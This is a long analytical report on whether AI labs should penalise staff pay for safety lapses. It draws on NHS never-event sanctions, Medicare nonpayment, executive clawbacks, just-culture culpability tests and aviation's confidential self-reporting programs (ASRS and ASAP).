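England tried financial penalties for the hospital errors that seem easiest to justify punishing. The National Health Service (NHS) keeps a list of "never events", serious incidents that it regards as wholly preventable because strong safeguards exist, such as operating on the wrong knee or leaving a swab inside a patient. Under NHS England's *Revised Never Events Policy and Framework* (2015), the public bodies that buy hospital care were to withhold payment for the treatment in which a never event happened and for treating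 its consequences.

The framework suggested capping the penalty at the cost of a month's inpatient stay, or at a sum such as £15,000, and let buyers waive it when a hospital had responded well. The money came from the hospital's income and no surgeon or nurse lost pay, so the policy threatened individuals far less than a forfeiture would.

NHS England's *Never Events policy and framework* (2018) removed the option of financial sanctions because people who responded to a consultation said that it reinforced the perception of a "blame culture". According to the foreword, the change does not weaken efforts to prevent never events. The document gives no figures on reporting before or after the sanctions, so it is evidence of how people in the health service felt about the penalty, and only indirect evidence of what they hid. Those feelings still matter because people decide whether to report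 based on what they expect to happen.

The NHS kept its rules against concealment. Under the 2018 policy, deliberately failing to report a never event is likely to count as a serious failing by both the staff and the organization, and to breach hospital regulations. The 2015 version was more detailed, allowing for disciplinary action against individuals who deliberately hid an event and for making a hospital's chief executive explain the failure in public. England therefore ended up with a penalty for hiding an error but no fine for the error itself. By the reporting arithmetic, this is the better combination when detection is unlikely.

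In 2021 England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch recommended taking seven of the 15 never events off the list until better safeguards existed, according to Patient Safety Learning (2021). If the investigators were right, hospitals may have lost income over events they had no reliable way to prevent. The NHS consulted again in 2024, this time on whether the whole framework was an effective way to improve safety, and Patient Safety Learning (2025) describes plans to revise the definition of a never event and the process.

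In October 2008 Medicare, the US federal health insurance program mainly for older people, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain conditions that patients had acquired during their stay. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) examined two types of catheter-related infection at 398 hospitals. It used counts that hospitals had collected for infection surveillance, which did not determine what Medicare paid. Infection rates were already falling before the policy and kept falling at about the same pace afterward, so the study found no effect.

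Hospital billing for infections changed more than infection rates did. Kawai, Calderwood and colleagues (2015) studied how often hospitals billed Medicare for the same two kinds of infection and found an immediate drop when the policy began. They warned that the drop might reflect changes in coding, which is how hospitals label a patient's conditions on a bill, and might not mean that patients benefited. Given the surveillance data, it looks very much as though hospitals changed their billing records because money depended on them.

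A third study was more favorable. Waters, Daniels and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions*, used a different set of hospital quality data and found that both infections declined about a tenth faster after the policy. Pressure sores and injuries from falls did not decline any faster, probably because hospitals had well-tested methods for preventing the infections and much weaker ones for the other two. A penalty seems most likely to improve care when staff already know what they should be doing.

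### Executive pay and corrected accounts

Clawbacks after accounting errors are the closest existing parallel to a safety forfeiture. The 2022 SEC rule requires them when a company issues a restatement, which is a correction to its published accounts. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) notes that the rule applies whether the cause was misconduct or a simple mistake. Executives therefore have a reason to prevent errors, but also to deny any that occur.

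Many companies had adopted clawbacks voluntarily long before the rule. A 2002 law had left enforcement to the SEC, which had won only five cases by September 2011. In *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2012) studied voluntary clawbacks, which company boards enforce. Their sample covered 343 companies that had introduced clawbacks by early 2010, according to HKUST (2012), the university where they did some of the work. They found that the likelihood of a restatement fell significantly more after adoption at these companies than it did over the same period at companies without clawbacks.

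Chan and colleagues concluded that the improvement was real. They checked whether careful companies had adopted clawbacks just to advertise that they were careful, and found no sign that adopters had been less prone to misstatements beforehand.

Their findings on auditors make that conclusion less certain. After a company adopted a clawback, its auditors charged less, finished sooner and reported fewer serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Chan and colleagues infer that the auditors put in less effort or assigned less experienced staff. Less thorough auditors will find fewer errors, which would also reduce restatements. Chan and colleagues recognize this problem and also examine how investors reacted. Share prices responded more strongly to the adopters' reported profits, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. But investors may have been reacting to the same reassuring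 signal as the auditors.

*Do Clawback Adoptions Influence Capital Investments?* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, cites half a dozen other papers that link clawbacks to better reporting, including deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin's *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* (2013). Some of the measures in these papers, such as fewer restatements, have the same weakness as any incident count, because the number can fall when companies simply disclose fewer errors. Loan terms avoid this problem, since lenders have their own money at risk and good reason to check whether the accounts are sound. Companies with clawbacks borrowed more cheaply and for longer.

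Pyzoha (2015), in *Why do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?*, studied what happens after an error comes to light. The 112 participants were senior finance officers with an average of 20 years' experience, and 58% were chief financial officers. Each imagined being the finance chief of a company whose auditor wanted to restate the previous year's accounts because it considered the company's method of valuing equipment too aggressive. Agreeing would trigger a clawback. According to Posner (2015), the imagined pay was $2.5 million, of which half the participants stood to lose 40% ($1 million) and the rest 80% ($2 million). Pyzoha also varied whether the auditor had long or little experience of the industry.

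When the auditor did not know the industry well, participants with $2 million to lose were about 40% less likely to accept the restatement than those with $1 million to lose. The amount at stake made almost no difference when the auditor knew the industry well. Participants most often objected that the auditor's method was subjective, which they could do without lying because the accounting standard left room for argument.

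Nobody's real pay was at risk in the experiment. Every participant faced a clawback, so the experiment shows the effect of a larger clawback but not the effect of having one at all. It also doesn't show how much of the fall in restatements comes from this kind of resistance. Pyzoha claims only that resistance could partly offset the deterrent effect of clawbacks and contribute to the lower number of restatements.

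In a later experiment described by CPA Practice Advisor (2019), penalties had similarly mixed effects in a different setting. They spurred people to greater effort but also led them to exaggerate or falsify what they had achieved. Research on the value of clawbacks is also mixed, according to the American Accounting Association, which mentions findings that managers subject to them alter company operations in ways that may harm shareholders in the long run.

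The newest evidence comes from the mandatory rule. University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025) summarizes a working paper that used data from 2019 to 2024 to compare companies that had to adopt a clawback with those that already had one. The newly affected companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their earnings sooner. They did not raise chief executives' pay to make up for the risk, although critics had predicted they would.

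Spending more to find errors is stronger evidence of real care than a fall in restatements, because a company that only wanted to hide errors would have little reason to do it. Audit fees rose, whereas they had fallen under voluntary clawbacks. But accounting errors often take years to surface, so the researchers could not yet tell whether errors had become less common. Only a handful of companies had recovered any pay. One was Macy's, which took back $600,000 in executive bonuses in April 2025 after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses over three years.

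Executives subject to clawbacks seem to take more care to prevent problems, but they also seem to resist more when one occurs. Outside auditors can limit this resistance if they know the business well enough to win arguments with them.

### How closely these settings resemble an AI lab

None of these studies combined real pay penalties for individuals, a comparison group and an independent count of incidents. Each study's setting also differs from an AI lab in ways that affect what a lab can learn from the results.

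Injured workers have a personal reason to report that AI engineers lack. A carpenter with a damaged back needs treatment and may be owed compensation, yet many carpenters still stay silent. An engineer who gives an AI agent too much access isn't injured, so she loses nothing by keeping quiet unless someone finds out. On the other hand, the carpenters answered their questionnaire in a weak economy, when other people were waiting to replace them. AI engineers can probably find new work more easily, although they would lose their unvested equity if they left.

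The prizes on building sites were also small, so they are a poor guide to the effect of penalties that could reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. OSHA's warning about substantial rewards suggests that people are more likely to stay silent when more money is at stake. A forfeiture also singles out one person for blame, as discipline does, whereas a lost bonus is shared by the whole crew. The carpenters' answers about discipline are therefore probably the better comparison, and they are the most discouraging result in the study.

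Hospitals are a closer comparison to AI labs, since in both, skilled people make difficult judgments in a complicated system and their mistakes can harm outsiders. But never events are failures that have happened before and that hospitals are supposed to know how to prevent. An AI lab could write a similar short list, which might include copying a model's weights to an unprotected server. Most research errors, such as designing a test that fails to reveal a dangerous ability, could not go on that list because nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent them. In the American evidence, penalties did least to reduce the conditions that hospitals had no proven way to prevent.

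The hospital penalties also fell on institutions, so they are better evidence about fining a lab than about making its staff forfeit pay. An institution that loses money can still put pressure on its staff. For example, a manager whose department has cost the hospital £15,000 can show displeasure in ways that no policy covers.

Executive pay is the closest match to AI labs in the sums at stake and the people involved. Many AI lab employees could lose the $1 million or $2 million at stake in Pyzoha's experiment, and senior researchers, like finance chiefs, have the standing to argue with whoever reviews their work. The conditions under which the finance chiefs resisted are also common at labs. Accountants have published standards and outside auditors, but people still disagree about what counts as an adequate safety test, and an internal reviewer may know less about a model than the team that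 built it. A researcher who stood to lose pay could therefore dispute almost any finding in good faith.

A lab has an advantage over a building site because its computer systems record part of what people do. In 2010 OSHA set a goal of auditing about 350 worksites over two years by comparing injury logs with workers' medical records. A lab could do something similar by searching a sample of its system logs for lapses and checking what share staff had already reported. If the search found 40 lapses and staff had reported 10 of them, the reporting rate would be 25%, and the lab could watch whether that rate fell after it introduced a penalty. The estimate would probably be too high for lapses that leave no trace, because people are more willing to report what they expect the lab to find anyway.

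## How just culture separates honest error from punishable conduct

To apply just culture to pay, an AI lab would need a test that distinguishes honest error from reckless or deliberate wrongdoing. Staff would also need to be able to predict the test's result, because an engineer decides whether to report a mistake before anyone has judged it.

### Reason's culpability questions

The best-known test comes from the British psychologist James Reason. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) thought it as unacceptable to promise immunity for all unsafe acts as to punish every one. Staff usually know which colleagues habitually bend the rules, and seeing them go unpunished damages morale. In Reason's test, an investigator asks a series of questions in a fixed order about one person's act. Several people may contribute to an accident, so the investigator repeats the questions for each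 unsafe act.

| Question | What the answer means |
|---|---|
| Did the person intend both the act and the harm? | Yes: sabotage or other malicious damage |
| Had the person taken an unauthorized substance? | Yes: substance abuse, less blameworthy if it was for a medical condition |
| Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? | Yes, and the procedure was available, workable, clear and correct: possible reckless violation. Yes, but the procedure was deficient: violation induced by the system |
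| Would a comparable person have done the same? | No, despite adequate training and experience: possible negligent error. No, but training, selection or experience fell short: error induced by the system |
| Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? | Yes: blameless error, but the person needs training or counseling. No: blameless error |

In the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston, the investigator imagines someone else in the same job, with similar qualifications and experience, and asks whether that person would probably have acted differently given how events looked at the time. If not, blaming the individual only obscures faults in the system. Reason also suggests asking the individual's peers whether they could be sure of not making the same mistake.

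Failing the substitution test does not prove guilt. A technician's faulty wiring contributed to a rail disaster at Clapham Junction in London. A properly trained technician would not have worked that way, but this one was largely self-taught and poorly supervised, so Reason attributes the error mainly to the system.

Reason regards malicious damage and the dangerous use of drink or drugs as wholly unacceptable. He places less serious cases in a gray area, which ranges from drug use with a medical excuse down to possible negligence and includes both kinds of violation. He treats all other unsafe acts as blameless unless there are aggravating factors, and suggests that perhaps 90% or more fall into this blameless group. If AI labs are similar, a forfeiture rule should affect at most about one lapse in ten.

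He also warns that delayed punishment generally fails to improve behavior and causes resentment, even among people who were not punished. This is a particular problem for clawbacks, because a lab might demand the money back years after the lapse.

### Marx's three classes

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who worked on aviation safety, brought these ideas to American hospitals. His *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001) used four overlapping categories: human error, negligence, knowing violation of rules, and recklessness. By his 2007 PSNet interview, *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, he had settled on three categories, each with its own response.

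Human error, such as drifting above the speed limit without noticing, is a reason to learn and make the system safer. For at-risk behavior, such as a nurse skipping an identity check because she knows the patient, Marx recommends coaching the person and changing whatever encourages the shortcut. He considers punishment appropriate for reckless behavior, such as drunk driving, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

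Breaking a rule on purpose is therefore not enough to make someone reckless. US aviation regulators exclude deliberate violations from the immunity they offer pilots who report, which Marx considers rational, but he sees a drawback. One US airline found knowing violations in more than half of its maintenance mishaps. Most of these violations had become customary among mechanics who did not realize how much danger they added. If the airline punished every knowing violation, mechanics would claim to have followed the procedure, and the airline would never learn what they customarily did.

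Whether a shortcut counts as reckless also depends on what the organization tolerates. Everyone in a hospital would call a surgeon reckless for operating without scrubbing, yet Marx estimates that doctors on rounds follow hand-cleaning standards only about half the time, and nobody disciplines them. If a hospital declares that skipping a safety check is reckless, it has to enforce the rule, or staff will start skipping the check again.

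Negligence is harder to classify, because a negligent person misses a risk they should have noticed. Marx quotes legal writers who disagree about whether the threat of punishment makes such people more careful. He believes the lessons from honest reports are worth more than any extra care from the threat of punishment, and points to large falls in accidents in industries that made reporting safe, though he gives no figures.

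### The test that English hospitals use

NHS England's *Being fair tool*, published in May 2025, is a current version of the test. *Restorative Just Culture* (Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker, 2024) notes that the previous guide, from 2018, had drawn criticism for concentrating on individual failings. NHS England restricts the new tool to rare cases in which a hospital's review of the wider system has raised concerns about someone's conduct or fitness to practice. A member of the patient safety team and a member of the workforce team then apply the tool together.

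Reviewers start with the substitution test and check whether the person received the same training as their peers and normal supervision. They then apply the foresight test, checking whether an agreed protocol or accepted practice covered the task and whether people could follow it. If the protocol or practice was unworkable, reviewers drop their questions about the individual unless they still suspect recklessness, willful neglect or malice. They then consider deliberate harm, followed by illness or substance use, and finally mitigating circumstances.

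James Reason begins with the person's intentions, whereas NHS England's tool requires reviewers to examine colleagues' behavior and the rules first. That order should make reviewers less likely to settle on a culprit early. But the tool does not limit discipline to reckless conduct. Someone who ignored a workable protocol that peers would have followed, and who has no illness or other excuse, could face retraining, supervision or disciplinary action.

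### Three cases at an AI lab

Suppose an engineer tries to change how often a monitor checks an AI agent's actions, but mistypes the setting and switches the monitor off for six hours. She did not mean to switch it off, was not under the influence of drugs or alcohol, and was not breaking any rule. Her colleagues admit they could have made the same mistake, because the software accepts the wrong value without a warning. James Reason would call the error blameless, and David Marx would call it human error. Making her forfeit pay for this slip would be unjustified, and it would encourage the next engineer who makes one to switch the monitor back on and say nothing.

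It could complicate the result if the lab requires a second engineer to approve changes to monitors and the engineer knowingly skipped that step. James Reason considers a slip more culpable if the person was breaking a safety rule at the time, because breaking such rules makes errors more likely and more dangerous. The investigators would then need to find out why she skipped the approval and whether other engineers usually obtain it.

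Suppose a team releases a model without a required evaluation because running it would have meant missing the launch date. Other teams have done the same, and managers knew. The team knowingly broke a rule, so its culpability depends largely on whether the rule was workable. If the evaluation takes five days and the schedule left two, James Reason would probably blame the system. David Marx would call it at-risk behavior, provided the team really thought the evaluation was a formality. The lab should coach the team and fix the schedule. It would struggle to justify making the team forfeit pay, especially if earlier teams had lost none.

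If every team skips the evaluation, every team passes the substitution test, however dangerous the practice is. Following Marx's advice on enforcement, the lab can announce that it will treat any further skipped evaluation as reckless, then allow enough time for the work and hold everyone to the rule. A team that skipped the evaluation after that could fairly lose pay. So could a team leader who read a colleague's warning about a dangerous ability and released the model anyway, because the leader knowingly took a substantial risk just to meet a deadline.

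Finally, a researcher might change a failing evaluation score to a pass before colleagues decide whether to release a model. Marx's 2001 primer includes a similar scenario in a hospital blood service. A technologist who disliked her supervisor avoided asking for a required second check and forged a colleague's initials to make it look as if the check had been done. The blood was correct and no patient was harmed, but Marx still classed her conduct as reckless because she knew the risk.

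The researcher presumably intended no harm, so he is not a saboteur in Reason's sense. But he knowingly broke a workable rule, and few of his peers would have done the same. Forfeiture is easiest to justify in this case, even if the model never harms anyone. A penalty can deter a deliberate act, and the lab would probably lose few reports by imposing one. His colleagues also cannot protect themselves from a danger he has hidden from them.

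Before cutting a researcher's pay for dishonesty, the lab would have to prove that he meant to deceive. A researcher who removes three faulty test questions and records the change is doing ordinary work, even though the removal raises the score. How much pay a dishonest researcher should lose, and whether a confession should reduce the penalty, are separate questions.

### Judging a decision after harm

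Labs often discover lapses because something went wrong, so the people deciding on a penalty usually know how events turned out. That knowledge makes it hard for them to judge what a careful person would have foreseen.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who were not told the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34% and a Gurkha victory 21%. Those told that the British had won gave a British victory 57%, and those told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but it still influenced their estimates.

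Whether someone was reckless depends on how large the risk seemed at the time. Reviewers who know that a skipped evaluation would have revealed a dangerous ability are likely to think the danger was obvious, and so to mistake at-risk behavior for recklessness. The substitution test offers only limited protection, because the peers reviewers consult usually know the outcome too.

Outcome bias leads people to rate the same decision lower when it turns out badly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) asked students to rate a doctor's decision to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients, on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both versions. The students they asked about this said that outcomes should not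 count.

Marx describes a Texas hospital that built this bias into its rules by giving nurses penalty points for each medication error. The type of error, the method of giving the drug and the class of drug together added at most 17 points. The outcome added 5 points if no harm followed and 70 if the patient died. A single harmless error could therefore score at most 22, which meant a written warning even if the nurse was intoxicated, while any error followed by a death exceeded the 55 points at which a nurse could lose her job.

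A bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. The students in Baron and Hershey's study had all the relevant facts, but a lab's reviewers seldom do, and an accident may be the first sign that a team has been taking large risks. Reviewers therefore have good reason to investigate harm closely, but only weak reason to set a higher penalty because of it once they know the facts.

Penalties that depend on harm also deter poorly. If skipping a test leads to harm once in 200 times, a lab that acts only after harm will penalize one of every 200 people who skip it. The lab would have to take $2 million from that person to match the average penalty of taking $10,000 from everyone who skips the test.

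### Dekker's objection

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues in *Just culture* (2008) that the search for a clear line between honest error and punishable conduct is misguided, because no act is culpable in itself. People judge it culpable afterward, and they could usually describe the same event in other ways. For example, prosecutors charged a British surgeon in New Zealand with manslaughter after three patients died during or just after his operations. Dekker points out that one could also blame the lack of regular skill checks for surgeons, or the hospital that gave him only medical students to assist him.

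Dekker finds the same difficulty in Reason's questions. Staff constantly adapt written procedures because no procedure fits every situation, and in hindsight it is easy to claim that the written one would have worked. *Line Drawing* (Darby, 2012), a review of Dekker's later book, quotes him as calling it "really quite useless" merely to advise organizations to sort acts into errors, at-risk acts and recklessness, because someone still has to decide which is which.

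Dekker's main concern is who makes that decision. He notes that a regulator with the power to prosecute may use that power to distract from its own failings. A lab's executives would have a similar conflict of interest if they set a deadline that could not be met safely and then judged whether the team that met it had been reckless. The company would also keep any pay it cancelled. Dekker recommends a safety department outside the normal chain of command, a role for peers in decisions about the individual involved, and clear advance notice of what happens after an incident.

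He also wants organizations to abolish financial penalties after incidents, because penalties make incidents shameful and lead people to hide them. Fear of punishment can also affect records other than written reports. Prosecutors in New Zealand obtained a cockpit voice recording after a fatal crash in 1995, and pilots soon began disabling the recorders. Engineers who feared forfeiture might likewise keep fewer logs, which would lower the probability of detection that the penalty depends on.

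Dekker's argument is more convincing about procedure than about abolishing penalties. Every judgment of conduct depends partly on who makes it, but he accepts that people can make such judgments. An independent panel that includes expert peers would remove much of the conflict of interest. It would probably still conclude that changing a failing score to a pass was dishonest, although it might disagree about the team that skipped an evaluation.

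### Restorative just culture and Mersey Care

Dekker favors a restorative just culture, in which an organization responds to an incident by asking who was hurt, what they need, and whose job it is to meet that need. People who made a mistake may be among those hurt. For them, being accountable means explaining what happened and helping to put it right. NHS England has adopted part of this approach by asking reviewers to consider Dekker's three questions before they use its own tool.

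The best-known trial of just culture took place at Mersey Care, an NHS trust with about 8,000 staff that provides mental health and community care in and around Liverpool. Over 18 months, the trust replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations among everyone affected. It also stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat, and removed judgmental language from its policies.

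Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, found that disciplinary and suspension cases in two operational units of an NHS trust fell from 66 to 37. Reports of adverse events rose by 7% to 18% a year from 2014 to 2017. They estimated the economic benefit at about £2.5 million, or 1% of the trust's costs.

The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. A freeze on suspensions was almost certain to reduce the number of cases, and the rise in reports is counted from a date before the new approach began. The study had no comparison trust, and Kaur and colleagues assumed that half of the savings came from the change. Dekker and two of the trust's executives were among the five authors, and most interviewees held senior posts.

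Research elsewhere is limited too. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* describes a restorative program in which the average number of recommendations from reviews rose from 1.9 to 3.9 per incident, but more recommendations do not necessarily mean safer care. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues cite a review that found little empirical evidence on the benefits of just culture in healthcare.

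They also describe a European airline that lets crews replay the data from a puzzling flight and discuss it, after agreeing that no other safety or disciplinary investigation will follow. A lab could let engineers review an AI agent's logs on the same terms, but it would find that promise very hard to keep if the logs showed that someone had falsified a safety result.

### Managers and repeat offenders

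Under Reason's method, an investigator can put the same questions to a manager as to an engineer. Even so, critics often complain that just culture blames "the system" and lets the managers who run it escape, and in practice they are partly right. Setting an unrealistic deadline often breaks no written rule, so a manager who does it is unlikely to count as having violated a procedure.

Status also affects how people apply the rules. Marx told PSNet that hospital staff had radically different ideas of accountability for a doctor and a nurse who both failed to clean their hands. A lab might be similarly reluctant to penalize a famous researcher.

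Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe a case in which the wrong person was blamed. A worker who shipped dangerous goods told a supervisor six times that a load was badly packed and unlabeled, but it went out anyway. The worker received 15 fines of up to €1,500 each, which the authorities later withdrew. The supervisor, who heard the warnings and had the authority to stop the shipment, was the better candidate for a penalty. At a lab, forfeiture would be easier to justify for a manager who overrode a warning than for the engineers who followed orders. Dekker cautions that managers may have faced conflicting demands from above, which is a reason to continue the inquiry up to senior executives.

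Reason and Marx recommend help without punishment for people who keep making honest mistakes. Reason holds that past slips do not necessarily make the latest one more culpable, though they may show that the person needs training or a different job. Marx adds that the job itself may be the cause, since badly designed equipment leads anyone to make repeated errors. But a lab could reasonably treat a dangerous shortcut as reckless if someone repeats it after coaching, because they now know the risk.

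Even when an AI lab means to help an employee by easing them out of an unsuitable job, they lose their unvested equity, just as they would if the lab dismissed them. Individual records can also mislead, as report counts can, because a lab that counts self-reports against people will end up treating its most honest staff as repeat offenders.

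## How aviation protects people who report their own mistakes

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude and corrects the error before anyone notices can report it or stay silent. An engineer who briefly gives an AI agent the wrong access has much the same choice. Aviation regulators want to hear about such errors and have spent fifty years working out what to promise the people who report them. In the United States, a pilot can report to NASA or to the airline, and each route offers different protection. European law goes further and restricts what employers may do with a report.

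### Reporting to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses American pilots and can fine them or suspend their licenses, so few would want to report their own mistakes to it. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), reports go instead to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and has no power to punish pilots. Air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else with a safety concern can use the system too.

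Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they forward it, with the name attached, to the FAA and to the Justice Department or the federal accident investigators. Otherwise, they can use the strip to contact the reporter for missing details. They then stamp the strip with the date, return it to the reporter and keep no copy. They also delete anything else that might identify the reporter or other people in the report. The FAA has promised not to ask for these reports, and its regulations forbid it to use them in enforcement, except for crimes and accidents. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

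The FAA may still hear about the same breach from someone else, such as a controller who saw the aircraft on radar. The returned strip then proves that the pilot reported it, and the FAA will impose no fine or suspension if the case meets four conditions:

- The breach was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
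- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the breach, or of the day when they learned or should have learned of it.

The FAA waives only the sanction. It can still formally find that the pilot broke the rules, and that finding rules out another waiver for five years.

A pilot who reports an ordinary slip is no worse off than one who stays silent, because the report is confidential, and is better off if the FAA learns of the slip another way, because the waiver then protects her. An engineer who reports her own mistake to her employer has no such assurance, because the company that reads her report would also be the one to cut her pay.

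The protection ends if the mistake causes an accident. Two pilots can make the same error, and only the one who avoids an accident can report it safely. That seems unfair, for the same reasons that it is unfair to base penalties on harm. But the government has less need to offer immunity in exchange for information about an accident, because investigators will examine it anyway.

NASA can act on just a few reports when they fit a pattern. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night whom controllers cleared to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning it was 4,800 feet. It was the second report of this kind from the area, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures there. Neither pilot had crashed, so an accident investigation would never have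 found the problem.

### How the FAA narrowed the immunity

The FAA had tried to collect such reports before, through a program for near misses between aircraft that ran from 1968 to 1971. The program offered immunity for about a year. According to Eisenbraun, the FAA then revoked the immunity, reports fell sharply, and the agency abandoned the program.

In December 1974 an airliner crashed in the mountains of northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The FAA started a reporting program the following April and collected the reports itself. Most aviation organizations opposed it because they believed the agency had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study. The FAA then brought in NASA as an "honest broker", and the number of reports rose about tenfold.

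Trust may explain this increase better than immunity does, though the increase is often taken as evidence for immunity. The FAA seems to have also offered to waive penalties in its own program, and hardly anyone filed a report. The main change in 1976 was that someone outside the FAA read the reports, although the aviation organizations also began recommending the system to their members.

The original terms were more generous than today's. If anyone reported an incident on time, the FAA waived its penalties for everyone involved, except in cases such as accidents, crimes and gross negligence. The designers expected 2,000 reports a year and received more than 5,000. About 70% of the reports contained information about human error.

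In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced a plan to keep the reports anonymous but abolish the waiver. Bond said the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324. On those figures, about a quarter of the pilots the FAA would have penalized avoided a penalty. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond also argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems the reports revealed.

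Congressman John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, disputed the damage. About 28% of the blocked cases failed because the FAA had not asked NASA within 45 days whether a report existed, and Burton found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures in another 40%. NASA's managers checked about 3,300 of the FAA's inquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. In 21 of those 175 cases, the pilot's conduct did not qualify for the waiver, but FAA staff apparently did not know the rules well enough to proceed.

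Bond's complaint about the blank forms was weaker than it sounds, because a system for learning from mistakes benefits when people file in doubtful cases, even if they do so to protect themselves. Bond's better argument was that the original terms let people break the rules repeatedly without penalty, as long as they reported it.

The two sides compromised later that year. The FAA wrote the ban on using reports for enforcement into its regulations. In return, the waiver would cover only people who could prove they had filed their own report and who had no earlier violation. The FAA would also complete its investigations and could record a finding. Today's terms are similar, except that an earlier violation disqualifies someone for only five years.

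The president of the controllers' union had warned that controllers would be reluctant to report fully if doing so implicated colleagues. Eisenbraun expected the new rule to lead more people to file on each incident, because each needed their own protection. Writing only a year later, he could not tell which effect would be larger. For a lab, the rule has one advantage over amnesty for only the first person to confess: once one member of a team decides to report, the others have a reason to give their own accounts, and no one loses protection by reporting later.

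### Reporting to the airline

Airlines have to fix most of their problems themselves, and de-identified reports in a national database are of limited help. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to their own company, which shares the reports with the regulator. Under the standard terms in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the airline, the FAA and usually a labor union sign an agreement, and each appoints one member of a review committee.

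The committee first decides whether to accept a report. Its members aim for a consensus, meaning a decision they can all live with, even if it isn't everyone's first choice. If they cannot agree about a possible violation, the FAA's member decides. Other managers are not supposed to intervene.

The committee accepts reports by default, and since 2018 federal law has presumed that a report qualifies. The committee must exclude reports of reckless or intentional breaches, of acts outside the person's job, and of what the FAA calls the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. It may also exclude a report if the person has repeated a lapse the committee already dealt with.

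Late reports are less of a problem than under ASRS. The committee may consider timing unless the report is sole-source, meaning that all the available evidence of the event comes from the report itself. This exception makes sense because a voluntary report is useful even when it is late.

The FAA takes no action against someone whose report the committee accepts. The committee may require corrective action, such as training, mentoring or counseling, and withdraws its acceptance if the person does not complete it. The company is supposed to keep any mention of the corrective action out of the person's training and personnel files. The committee can also recommend changes to the company's own procedures. The company may refuse, but the program's database then records why.

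If a report implicates a colleague who hasn't filed one, the committee can invite that colleague to report too and receive the same protection. If the colleague doesn't respond in time, the FAA may investigate. A lab could use a similar invitation to protect people who watched an engineer skip a test, without giving immunity to anyone who refuses to help.

Some rejected reports keep partial protection. If the committee excludes a report for reckless or intentional conduct outside the Big Five, the FAA may use only basic facts, such as the date, flight number and apparent breach, to start its own investigation, and the airline may not use the report for discipline. If the committee excludes a report under the Big Five, both the FAA and the airline can use its contents as evidence.

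A case in El Paso shows why the committee's independence matters. In January 2006, a mechanic died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine at the gate. The pilots reported the accident to ASAP within 24 hours, and the committee accepted the report. When another FAA inspector made a confidential complaint about that decision, the FAA's committee member, who had once flown for the same airline, passed it to the airline and the union. The pilots eventually received letters of warning, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009).

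The Inspector General, who audits the FAA, wanted the agency to exclude all accidents from its protected reporting program, since investigators would look into them anyway. The FAA objected that people might be more candid in a protected report than in an interview with federal investigators. The Inspector General replied that professionals would understand their duty to be candid, but the FAA had created the program because that duty alone was not enough. The FAA's 2020 list of exclusions still does not include accidents.

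### When the employer can still punish

The ASRS waiver binds only the FAA. An airline that learns of a mistake from its own records can still discipline the pilot, even if the pilot has the stamped strip from NASA. ASAP also limits the airline, because the airline signs the agreement, but under the FAA's terms the airline can still discipline someone using information it obtained independently of the report.

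*Voluntary Aerospace Safety Reports & Employee Discipline* (Conklin, 2024) explains that this holds even when the committee has accepted the report, as the FAA's chief counsel confirmed in 2015. In practice, airlines usually don't discipline people over accepted reports because they want more of them. Unions can also negotiate stronger protection.

Pilots have left the program over this issue. Delta's pilots withdrew in December 2006 and returned in January 2009. Their union objected when the airline interviewed pilots who had filed reports and made them take extra flying tests. American Airlines and its pilots' union could not agree on wording to limit discipline based on independent information, and their program lapsed. Pilots at US Airways and Comair also left after disputes over how their airlines treated pilots who filed reports, according to the Office of Inspector General.

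These disputes were partly about what counts as punishment. The airlines could describe an extra test as training, but many pilots saw it as punitive. Their view seems reasonable, since a failed test can presumably damage a career. A lab would face the same suspicion if, after people reported mistakes, it took them off important projects and called this support.

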